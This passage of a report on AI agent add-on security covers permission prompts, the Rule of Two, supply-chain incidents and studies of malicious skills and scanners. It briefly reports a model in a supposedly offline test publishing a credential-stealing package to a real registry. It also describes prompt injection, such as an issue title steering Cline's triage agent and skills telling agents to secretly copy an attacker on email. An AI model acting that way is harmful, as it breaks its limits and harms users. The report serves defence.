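Builders can make permission prompts more useful by asking less often. Asking about every tool call would soon become tiresome, since 44 of the 100 tasks in AuthBench need at least three calls and 26 need at least five. Only 6 per cent of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. A prompt should also show the details that matter, such as the recipient and the data, in ordinary language and without making the user scroll.

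Claude Code's Auto mode replaces many permission prompts with a model that blocks calls it judges to be irreversible, destructive or outside the user's declared environment. This keeps users from approving calls out of habit, but enforcement again depends on a model that can make mistakes. A builder could use such a model for routine calls and reserve permission prompts for the few that could do serious harm.

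### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that builders can apply without tracing data or writing detailed policies. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

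The rule is close to Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta, but it covers more than data theft because its third property also includes changes such as deleting files. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's mailbox and sends replies. Like Ingrid's assistant, it has all three properties. To follow the rule, a builder could let Ingrid's assistant read strangers' mail and draft replies, but leave the sending to her.

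A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two of the properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads strangers' mail and has access to private files can still give its user false information, even if it cannot send anything out. An agent with the second and third properties can delete the wrong file by mistake. The rule aims to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, which is a narrower goal than safety.

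The rule also depends on where a session ends, because Ingrid's notes folder can carry an injected instruction into a later session. The developer therefore has to treat the saved notes as untrusted or remove outside text from them. FIDES addresses the same problem more precisely, because its labels can follow individual pieces of data while the agent continues to use its other tools, but it requires much more work from the developer.

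### Hostile add-ons

These defences are generally better at containing hostile content returned by an honest add-on than a hostile add-on itself. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES would treat a poisoned description as trusted text. CaMeL's planning model also needs a description of each tool, and a poisoned one could lead it to include a harmful step in the plan. Rules about who may receive private data would still apply to that step.

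Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. PAuth can reject a false account balance from a service that has no authority over the account, but it relies on the bank itself to report the balance truthfully.

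IsolateGPT treats add-ons as possible attackers and keeps each one's instructions out of the others' contexts. Its hub still reads the add-ons' descriptions to choose which one to use, and Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted those descriptions. A dishonest add-on can also keep any data that the user allows it to receive.

Malicious local code can avoid these checks. If an unrestricted MCP server opens Ingrid's files when the host application starts it, there is no tool call for Progent to check, no labelled data for FIDES to follow and no message for IsolateGPT's hub to relay. A sandbox around the agent does not help if the server runs outside it. Before the server's code starts, the host application has to restrict the server to the files and network addresses it needs. If Ingrid's notes script can reach only her notes folder, it cannot copy her contracts, but it can still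 falsify her notes.

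## Supply-chain trust: who made the add-on and whether it has changed

Isolation and permission checks limit the harm a hostile add-on can do. To avoid installing one, users need to know who made the add-on and whether it has changed since somebody examined it. Marketplaces often reduce this information to one badge, such as "verified", which could be the answer to any of four questions.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What can still go wrong |
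|---|---|---|
| Who published the add-on? | The publisher's login or digital signature | The user receives an altered copy |
| Is this the copy they published? | A match with the publisher's original | The copy is a new update that nobody has examined |
| Did anyone review this version? | A record of the review, tied to the exact files | The reviewer missed something, or the add-on loads other material later |
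| Does it behave well? | Tests, and monitoring while it is in use | It behaves differently tomorrow |

Ingrid may know which volunteer wrote her notes skill and still download a copy that somebody else has altered. Even a genuine copy may be last night's update, which no reviewer has seen. And if a reviewer has read the skill, its script may still fetch instructions from a web page that has changed since the review.

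Provenance is evidence about who produced a piece of software and how it reached the user. It does not show that the software is harmless.

### Thompson's altered compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained why reading a program's source code is not enough to tell whether the program is safe. He described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to the new version. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and each later compiler would still contain them, so a reviewer could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong.

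Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an older operating system. He concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. Taken literally, that would rule out using almost any computer. In practice, an add-on's user also depends on the people who supplied the tools that built it and the servers that delivered it, few of whom are listed on the marketplace page.

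A user can read a skill's directions in the same plain text that the agent reads, but those directions may lead the agent to install packages, open web pages or load other skills, none of which the user has read.

### The postmark-mcp impersonation

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository on GitHub. Fifteen versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer.

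npm knew which account had uploaded the package. The failure was in taking the package's name as evidence that Postmark had published it. Checking that the developer was a real person would not have helped, because Koi found an apparently genuine software engineer with a history of legitimate projects.

Koi warned that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload of this one to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, about two days later. The number of earlier versions is therefore weak evidence that a tool has behaved well for a long time.

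Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through the package, but described this as a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, including the harmless versions. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove it from computers where it was already installed. Postmark advised users to uninstall it and to consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

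### The unauthorised Cline release

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen access token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline, a coding agent, on npm. Anyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, a separate agent they had not asked for. npm accepted the token as proof that the release came from Cline's developers.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to December 2025, when the company set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an instruction in a report's title could make it run a stranger's code. The agent could not publish software, but it shared temporary storage with the automated process that did. An attacker could plant files there for that process to use. Those files would have given the attacker the publishing credentials without any change to Cline's source code, much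 as Thompson's login program had a secret password that its source did not contain.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong npm token. Its management page showed no active tokens, so nobody noticed that the exposed one still worked.

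The bad release was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, and says OpenClaw poses no security risk. BeyondMachines disagrees, because the installation left a program with broad permissions running in the background. Cline is right that the known harm was small, but an agent that can run commands adds to a computer's attack surface even when its makers are honest.

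Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each release now carries a provenance attestation, a signed statement linking it to a specific version of the source code and run of the release process. Anyone who checks can easily recognise a release published with a stolen token. The attestation would not expose an attacker who got inside the release process, because it would correctly name Cline's own process. Cline closed that route separately by removing the shared storage from every process that handles publishing credentials.

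### Repositories that change hands

Many marketplaces list a skill's GitHub address but don't host its files. If the owner renames the GitHub account, anyone can register the old username, recreate the repository and supply every later download from the old address. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a study of 238,180 skills that found 121 relying on seven repositories open to this takeover. The most popular had over 2,000 downloads.

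*Plugin4Shell*, from the security company AIR, cites a larger figure from earlier research, in which 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against malicious add-ons, and the 134,000 figure counts the agents a hijacker could reach, not the people who lost data.

In these cases, the user may have correctly identified the publisher at installation, but the marketplace kept trusting the address after its owner had changed. The marketplace could avoid this by recording the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and stopping downloads if the number at that address changes. A recreated repository would have a different number.

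### The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

The code editor Cursor has its own extension marketplace, which copies extensions from a public registry, Open VSX, into a cache and serves them from there. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the cache.

Anthropic was the genuine publisher of the Claude Code extension, but it had not published the malicious copies. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that the malicious version was in Open VSX. After two weeks of investigation, Cursor reported that Open VSX had never held it. A user could therefore have detected the change by comparing their copy with the registry's, but not by checking the registry alone.

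According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users were affected. It collected details about the user's computer and tried to give the attacker remote access. Errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights made the remote access fail in all but unusual cases. The extension could still add the attacker's login key, send the details it had collected and install scripts that kept running after the user removed it.

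Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how the attacker reached the cache. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a supplier of AI training and computing services, and Fireworks exposed it. The attacker used the key to copy records of old coding sessions, some of which contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. With those, the attacker got into other internal tools and eventually obtained a credential for the cache. Most of the confirmed harm happened during these earlier steps, when the attacker copied archived source code, customer support data and some users' coding sessions.

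Cursor took the marketplace offline, checked the other extensions and rebuilt it. It also replaced its credentials and restricted which networks they can be used from. The first notice listed only version 2.1.313 of the extension. The November update added 2.1.312, so anyone who relied on the version number alone to tell whether they were affected would have had to check again.

A cryptographic hash can detect this kind of substitution. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. If h is the hash of the publisher's copy and H(x) is the hash of the downloaded file x, the editor should install the file only when

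H(x) = h

The editor has to get h from somewhere the attacker does not control, because an attacker who can replace a file in a cache can also replace a hash stored beside it. If the publisher signs h, the editor can detect the replacement even when the file and the hash arrive together.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is supposed to ensure that users run the same version that a reviewer examined. For plugins stored in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, the marketplace records a hash that identifies the reviewed version. The coding agent then uses that hash to request the version from Git.

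In May 2026, AIR discovered that four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) made this request without calculating H(x) to check that what they received matched h. Git also lets a repository's owner name versions, and an owner could choose a name that made Git return a different version from the pinned one. The agent would then install the different code while the pin still appeared to be in force.

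Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's report with the companies' own pages as of 27 September.

| Coding agent | Fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as immune to this kind of change in the repository, so an organisation that had reviewed and pinned every plugin would have had good reason to think it was protected.

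*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default. A malicious version could therefore replace a harmless one without the user doing anything. But the attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, by being its author, stealing the author's account or taking over the repository's address. AIR's figure of millions of vulnerable agents refers to agents with the flaw. Far fewer would have had a plugin whose repository an attacker controlled, and AIR's evidence comes from its own demonstrations.

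AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. The Cline compromise happened seven months before AIR's report, so the description is hard to defend.

### Changes that a pin cannot detect

A correctly verified pin fixes an add-on's files, but the add-on may depend on material outside them. In June 2026, AIR tested this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages. The skill directed the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. Those instructions were harmless when reviewers looked, but AIR changed them after the skill was accepted, without changing the skill itself. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the case through the public record on GitHub.

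The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR submitted the skill to a popular marketplace repository, with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The company says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The skill collected only the user's email address, but a real attacker could have asked the agent for files.

Users received the same version that the reviewers had examined. A stricter review would have rejected any skill that takes instructions from an outside address, or required the author to include those instructions in the package. Some skills need current information, such as a price list. A reviewer can allow a skill to fetch it if the host application treats whatever the skill fetches as untrusted data.

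A remote MCP server is harder to review because users never receive its code. The developer can change it at any time without issuing an update. The host application can store a hash of the server's tool descriptions and ask for approval again when they change. This would catch a newly poisoned description, but not a change in how the server handles data. If postmark-mcp had been a remote server, its descriptions could have stayed the same while it copied every email, and Koi could not have found the added line by reading the package.

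Attackers have also exploited the time between review and use on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that in August 2026 the security company Zenity described copies of existing skills to which attackers had later added credential-stealing code. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that people who had installed the skills still had to remove them by hand.

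In November, AIR reported a campaign it named TrojanPony, which hid malicious code in imitations of popular programming skills. The code stole developers' credentials and used them to infect other software projects. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, puts the number of affected repositories at 487 in its headline. Each stolen developer credential can give the attacker another genuine publisher's account.

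### Dependencies between skills

A skill may rely on other skills, software packages and outside services, each of which can have its own dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces these connections through 1,434,046 skills, downloaded from GitHub using the 6 June 2026 version of SkillsMP, an index of public skills.

Almost every skill had a name and a description, but only 20 per cent stated a version. Only 1.4 per cent had a field for listing dependencies, although 36.6 per cent had direct dependencies.

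| Direct dependency | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Another skill | 8.9% |
| A software package | 15.5% |
| An outside service, such as an MCP server | 22.3% |
| At least one of these | 36.6% |

Jia and colleagues found that about 72 per cent of the connections to npm packages came through other skills, so they were not visible in the skill that a user would install. In the most extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but those three led to 1,754 packages. This was far from typical, as the median skill had half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

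The researchers also searched for signs of danger, such as commands that download and run a program. Of the skills connected to such a sign, between 60 and 78 per cent had it only through a dependency. These signs justify a closer look but do not prove that a skill is malicious. Jia and colleagues also found 3,413 skills connected to axios, a popular package that attackers had once compromised, and all but 68 of the connections were indirect. A skill is in danger only if it installs a compromised version. Many of the instructions did not specify a version, so which one is installed depends on when somebody runs them.

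Some known threats were still available. One skill still referred to postmark-mcp, and other skills in its repository depended on that skill. The researchers also found that copies of a skill others had already reported as malicious remained in a different repository.

Names are a poor way to identify a dependency. Nearly 59 per cent of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and skills with the same name almost always contained different files. A skill's instructions may also name a package that does not exist, so whoever registers that name first decides what the agent installs.

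Trent describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, the model Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that mentioned a nonexistent Python package. Assuming the public registry was part of the simulation, it registered the name there and published a package that stole credentials. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, before the registry removed it. No human attacker had chosen to publish it, so investigating the publisher's motives would have been of little use.

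A component inventory lists everything a piece of software contains or depends on. Existing inventory tools look for formal lists of packages and miss dependencies that a skill mentions in ordinary sentences. Jia and colleagues compared five such tools with their own on 500 skills that they had labelled by hand. They scored each tool from 0 to 1 by combining the share of its reported dependencies that were real with the share of real dependencies it found. The best existing tool scored 0.25 and theirs scored 0.95. Part of the gap is due to the existing tools not being designed to find skills or services, but on packages alone the best of them still scored only 0.58, against 0.93 for the new tool.

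When a company learns that a package is malicious, an inventory helps it find which of its agents use that package. The inventory does not block the attack itself. After the postmark-mcp theft, a company with an inventory could have searched a list instead of having to search its computers.

### What marketplaces can check

Marketplaces differ greatly in what they require of publishers. When the security company Snyk examined ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, a publisher needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub required no review or signing. The age requirement would slow an attacker who needed many new accounts, but not one who had prepared accounts in advance or stolen an older one.

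Reviewing every add-on in a large public index by hand is unrealistic. SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills in June 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing every skill once would take about 273,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 150 people. This estimate excludes updates and dependencies, and ten minutes is not enough to study a skill that depends on hundreds of packages.

A marketplace can still make its claims more precise by showing separately who published an add-on and which version was reviewed and when, and by withdrawing the review mark as soon as the files change. Jia and colleagues recommend that registries require a list of each skill's dependencies with their type, source and version, and that installation tools warn users if any listed dependency has known dangers. Such a warning should also reach people who have already installed the skill, because removing a listing protects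 only future users.

An organisation can go further with a private catalogue, which holds its own copies of the add-ons its staff may install. A company that needs 40 add-ons can spend a day reviewing each one. Its copies do not change when a repository gets a new owner, and staff cannot install an impostor by mistake unless a reviewer has already mistaken it for the real add-on. However, the catalogue also becomes a target. Cursor's cache stored copies between the original registry and the user, and the attacker altered them. The host application should therefore verify files from a private catalogue as strictly as files from anywhere else.

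### Which measures would have stopped each incident

The table compares three measures on the incidents above. We assume that the user's own software carries out each check and that a delayed update is installed a week after its release.

| Incident | Publisher's signature | Verified pin to reviewed files | Week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | No, the impostor could sign too | Yes, for users who had pinned an earlier version | Only if somebody raised the alarm within the week |
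| Cline | Yes, if it had to come from the release process | Yes | Yes, if the updater skips withdrawn releases |
| Repository takeover | Yes, if the original owner had signed | Yes | Only if somebody noticed the takeover in time |
| AIR's test skill | No | No, the skill's files did not change | No |
| Plugin4Shell | No, if the plugin's own author was the attacker | Yes | Only if somebody noticed the swap in time |
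| Altered Claude Code extension | Yes | Yes | Only if the week starts when the copy appears |

Verified pinning works best, but it depends on reviewing the version first. A user who pins a malicious version will keep running it. Pinning also requires someone to review and approve each update, and a team that falls behind will keep using old versions with known flaws.

Signatures are easy to check automatically. They are most useful when the user already knows which publisher to expect, as with an extension from Anthropic. They offer little protection against an unknown publisher with a plausible name.

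The last row of the table shows a weakness in the usual practice of counting an update delay from the release date. Cursor's attacker did not announce a new release, and the altered file carried a version number that users expected. An updater that counted from the date of Anthropic's release could therefore have accepted the file on the day the attacker planted it.

### Delaying updates without delaying fixes

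Waiting to install an update gives other people time to discover a malicious release. The Cline release was available for about eight hours and the altered Claude Code extension for about 11, so users who waited even a day had a good chance of avoiding both. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp by examining the new version's code, so discovery does not have to depend on less cautious users installing a release first.

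Waiting works only if the updater also checks whether a release has been withdrawn. Cline published its corrected release about eight hours after the bad one, so an updater that installs the newest version at least one day old would have chosen the bad release for about eight hours the following day. Cline had marked it as deprecated by then, but npm still installs deprecated packages, with a warning. The formal security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), appeared on 19 February, two days after the release. A three-day delay combined with a check for advisories would have avoided the bad release.

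The main objection to delaying updates is that it also delays security fixes. Claude Code's fix for the Plugin4Shell flaw, for example, arrived in an ordinary update. Digital Matters found that the release notes listed nine items and did not mention the flaw. A company that postponed all updates except those labelled as security fixes would have postponed this one.

Anthropic released the fix on 16 June, and AIR published the flaw 93 days later, on 17 September. A company that waited a week to install the fix would have been protected for 86 days before attackers could read about the flaw, but one that updated every six months might still have been vulnerable in September. Short delays are much more dangerous when attackers already know about a flaw, because they can exploit it until the company updates.

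A reasonable policy is to delay routine updates by several days but install a fix at once if attackers are already exploiting the flaw it repairs. The publisher's announcement should not be enough to skip the delay, because someone with a stolen publishing token could label a malicious release as urgent. An independent advisory or a quick review by the company's staff is better evidence. The delay can also depend on what the add-on can do. A flaw in a unit converter that cannot open files or use the network can usually wait a week, while a flaw in a server that handles all of a company's email may justify an emergency review the same day.

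## How common hostile add-ons are and how well scanners find them

How much review an add-on needs depends partly on how common hostile add-ons are. Published rates range from 0.16 per cent to over a third, and nearly all are for skills, because public registries list hundreds of thousands of skills that researchers can download.

### Malicious, vulnerable and suspicious add-ons

An add-on is malicious if somebody built it to do harm, and vulnerable if it only has a flaw that others could exploit. A suspicious add-on contains something that a scanner or reviewer associates with attacks, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It may turn out to be malicious, vulnerable or harmless.

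In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and picked out 3,156 whose code or instructions seemed to handle credentials unsafely. They ran these in a sandbox with fake keys, and 1,427 behaved suspiciously. Reviewers judged 907 of those harmless because the skills had openly declared that they needed to send a key to a service. Of the other 520, 437 were vulnerable (2.6 per cent of the sample) and 83 were malicious (0.49 per cent).

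One vulnerable skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access tokens as debugging output, which put them in the model's context, where an injected instruction could make the model leak them. A malicious skill that advertised weather forecasts read the user's credentials file and sent it to an attacker. Both skills leak credentials, but reporting the problem to the developer would help only with the first.

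### A count of 157 among 98,380 skills

The 0.16 per cent figure comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected skills from two public registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and narrowed the collection in stages.

| Stage | Skills left | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a pattern seen in attacks | 4,287 | 4.4% |
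| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

The researchers used fixed rules to search the files for the patterns, and also had GPT-5.2 check the instructions for signs of manipulation. They then ran each of the 4,287 candidates several times in a container with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds, and watched for stolen credentials, undeclared network connections and attempts to gain more rights.

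A single publisher uploaded 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1 per cent). Each skill impersonated a different brand and installed code from an outside server, while assuring users that their credentials would never leave the computer. Without this publisher, the rate would have been 0.07 per cent. Because one attacker's batch of uploads more than doubled the rate, it is a poor forecast for any other month.

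Some of the others were harder to notice. One was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that led the agent to run a script that uploaded the user's files. Another contained instructions for the agent to blind-copy the attacker on every email addressed to several people, and not to mention it.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate flaws in the 157 skills, with 84.2 per cent in the main instruction file and only 8.5 per cent in scripts. When grouped by how they worked, 33.1 per cent of the flaws were what the researchers class as instruction-level attacks, such as overriding the user's wishes. Many of the rest were ordinary commands to download and run a program, which the attacker had written into the instructions. A scanner that reads only scripts would miss both kinds of attack.

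The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. This is some evidence that the labels were correct, though a registry loses little by removing a reported skill. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the result in *MALSKILLS*, they could obtain only 57 of the skills, and Liu and colleagues' published scanner detected 6 of those. Some of the attackers' servers may have gone offline by then, which would leave a sandbox with less to observe.

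### How far the count could be too low

Liu and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Another 4,130 skills matched a pattern but were not confirmed as malicious, and two researchers read 413 of them. Of those, 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, 4.9 per cent were legitimate security tools, and 1.9 per cent were attacks that needed more than one session to work.

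The total number of malicious skills would be about 4,080 (4.2 per cent of the collection) if every skill with an unfired trigger were malicious, and about 235 (0.24 per cent) if only those with multi-session attacks were.

The true figure is probably much closer to the lower one. A skill that acts only on a company's live servers may be hiding from a sandbox, but it may also be a tool for managing live servers. The paper says that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox but did not meet the reviewers' test for malice were benign tools, and that a smaller group had dormant or incomplete code. More than half of 605 would be at least 7 per cent of the unconfirmed skills, which does not fit well with finding only 4.9 per cent legitimate tools in the sample.

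In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) scanned the main files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75 per cent. When they inspected the highest-scoring ones by hand, they too found mostly harmless skills, in this case legitimate security tools that contain dangerous-looking commands because of what they do.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which also found 121 skills open to repository takeover, checked 2,887 flagged skills against the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15 still looked suspicious, which is 0.52 per cent of the flagged skills rather than of all skills. The method leans towards a harmless verdict because a language model read short extracts from each project, so a malicious skill in an ordinary-looking project could pass. Two reviewers also judged 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and found them all benign, but with a sample that small,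 up to about 15 per cent of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

### Why the published rates differ so much

*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports a larger count by the security company ESET, which examined 900,000 skills. During the first half of 2026, the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. The table shows ESET's later figures alongside the other counts.

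| Source | What was counted | Skills examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious, confirmed by running and review | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Malicious, flagged by a scanner and confirmed by review | 150,108 | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Palmer | Blocked as malicious | 900,000 | About 0.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, credentials study | Malicious and leaking credentials | 17,022 | 0.49% |
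| Chen and colleagues, SkillsMetric | Flagged by a scanner | 138,133 | 1.75% |
| ESET, in Palmer | Considered suspicious | 900,000 | About 3% |
| Earlier study, in Holzbauer and colleagues | At least one vulnerability | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Snyk, in Holzbauer and colleagues | A security flaw, including minor ones | 3,984 | 36.8% |
| ClawHub's own scanner, in Holzbauer and colleagues | Flagged by the scanner | 14,244 | 41.9% |

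The four counts of malicious skills agree to within about a factor of three, although they come from different registries and months. The high rates are for flaws and alarms rather than malicious skills. Yi Liu led both the study that produced the 26.1 per cent figure and the later one that confirmed 157 cases. The later paper describes the 26.1 per cent figure as a measure of potentially risky patterns that may be developers' mistakes.

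People sometimes repeat a count of one kind of problem as a count of another. Wang and colleagues write that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub. That number is 36.8 per cent of 3,984, and Holzbauer and colleagues describe the same share as having security pitfalls such as exposed keys. *MalSkillBench*, a 2026 test of scanners, puts Snyk's confirmed malicious payloads at 76, or 1.9 per cent.

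The choice of scanner alone can produce nearly the whole range of estimates of how common hostile add-ons are. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh. Of these, 31 per cent were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 skills (0.12 per cent) were flagged by all five.

ESET reported a fivefold rise in malicious skills, but their share of all skills could still have fallen, because the total may have grown faster. Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills later in 2026 as they had in January.

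### The ClawHub campaign

The largest known attack on a skill registry, which security companies call ClawHavoc, targeted ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,184 malicious skills by the security company Antiy. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's March 2026 figure of over 800, or roughly 20 per cent of the registry. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 on ClawHub on 9 March, of which 800 would be 4.3 per cent. Cisco's percentage probably describes the registry when it was smaller.

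Upload counts also exaggerate how varied the attacks are. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 were left after they removed identical copies. Guo and colleagues collected 703 from 50 accounts, and two of those accounts had uploaded 81 per cent of them.

Of the 703 skills, 86.3 per cent looked harmless but told the user or agent to install another program first, and that program carried out the attack. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency owners. Only 12 tried to change the agent's goals, identity or instructions, so most of the campaign was conventional malware delivered in a new way.

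A campaign like this can give one registry a much higher share of malicious skills than another. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.61 per cent) and 7 among 30,789 from Skills.sh (0.02 per cent). Both registries already had security checks. The ClawHub collection came partly from the archive, so some of the 230 may no longer have been available.

### Listings and installations

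All these rates are shares of listings, but the danger to users depends on installations. For example, in a registry of 1,000 skills with a million installations in total, two malicious skills would make up 0.2 per cent of listings. If each had five installations, they would account for 0.001 per cent of installations. If one of them imitated a popular skill and gained 100,000, they would account for about 10 per cent.

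Malicious skills can be obscure or widely installed. Of 62,219 skills on Skills.sh for which Holzbauer and colleagues compared alarms, only 755 had more than 1,000 installations, so an obscure malicious skill may reach hardly anyone. But Zenity's investigation of credential-stealing skills on the same registry found one family with more than 1.7 million installations in total, according to TechRadar. The number of people affected may be much lower, because one developer may install a skill on several machines and some installations may predate the malicious code. Zenity could not say how many people had lost data.

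### What scanners catch

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless ones. Guo and colleagues collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and took 27 from other tools' test files. A language model wrote the other 3,214, and the researchers kept each one only if a sandbox run showed evidence of the intended attack. The table shows the share of attacks that each of four scanner settings caught, grouped by where the attack was, and the share of harmless skills that each wrongly flagged.

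| Scanner | In code | In instructions | Split between both | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

The paper's abstract says that the strongest scanner collapses on prompt injection, but the paper's results give Sentry's scanner 97.6 per cent. The other scanners do have this weakness. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught only 35.8 per cent of the skills that slipped biased or false content into an agent's answers. Ordinary skills also tell an agent what to write, so a scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised purpose.

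VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 21.6 per cent of all the malicious skills but 87.9 per cent of those from ClawHub. It recognised the malware that the campaign delivered, but found only 3 of the 33 ClawHub skills that stole credentials directly. It wrongly flagged just 4 harmless skills, but the test was biased in its favour because the harmless set consisted of popular skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

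SkillsMetric tests a scanner based on fixed rules and statistics against 16 kinds of attack. The scanner found 93 per cent of the skills that sent data out, because code that reads a secret, encodes it and transmits it follows a recognisable pattern. It found 5 of 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 skills that destroyed the user's files. These skills delete files with the same command that a clean-up tool uses, and only the folder differs. With 11 examples, the true detection rate for destructive skills could be as high as 24 per cent, but any scanner of this type would have the same problem.

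Wang and colleagues designed MalSkills to detect attacks spread over several files. In their example, a skill's instructions ask the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the report, and a script uploads it. No single file reveals the theft. MalSkills lists the sensitive operations in every file, traces the data that passes between them, and has a language model judge the result. It caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones. Without the language model's judgement, it wrongly flagged 49.

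A scanner's detection rate can vary widely between collections of skills. Ou and colleagues ran SkillWard, an open-source scanner, on three collections. It caught 82 per cent of the malicious skills in one, 61 per cent in MalSkillBench and 7 per cent of the 157 that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. AI-Infra-Guard was more consistent, catching between 87 and 91 per cent, but it wrongly flagged between 17 and 24 per cent of harmless skills.

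### How often an alarm is right

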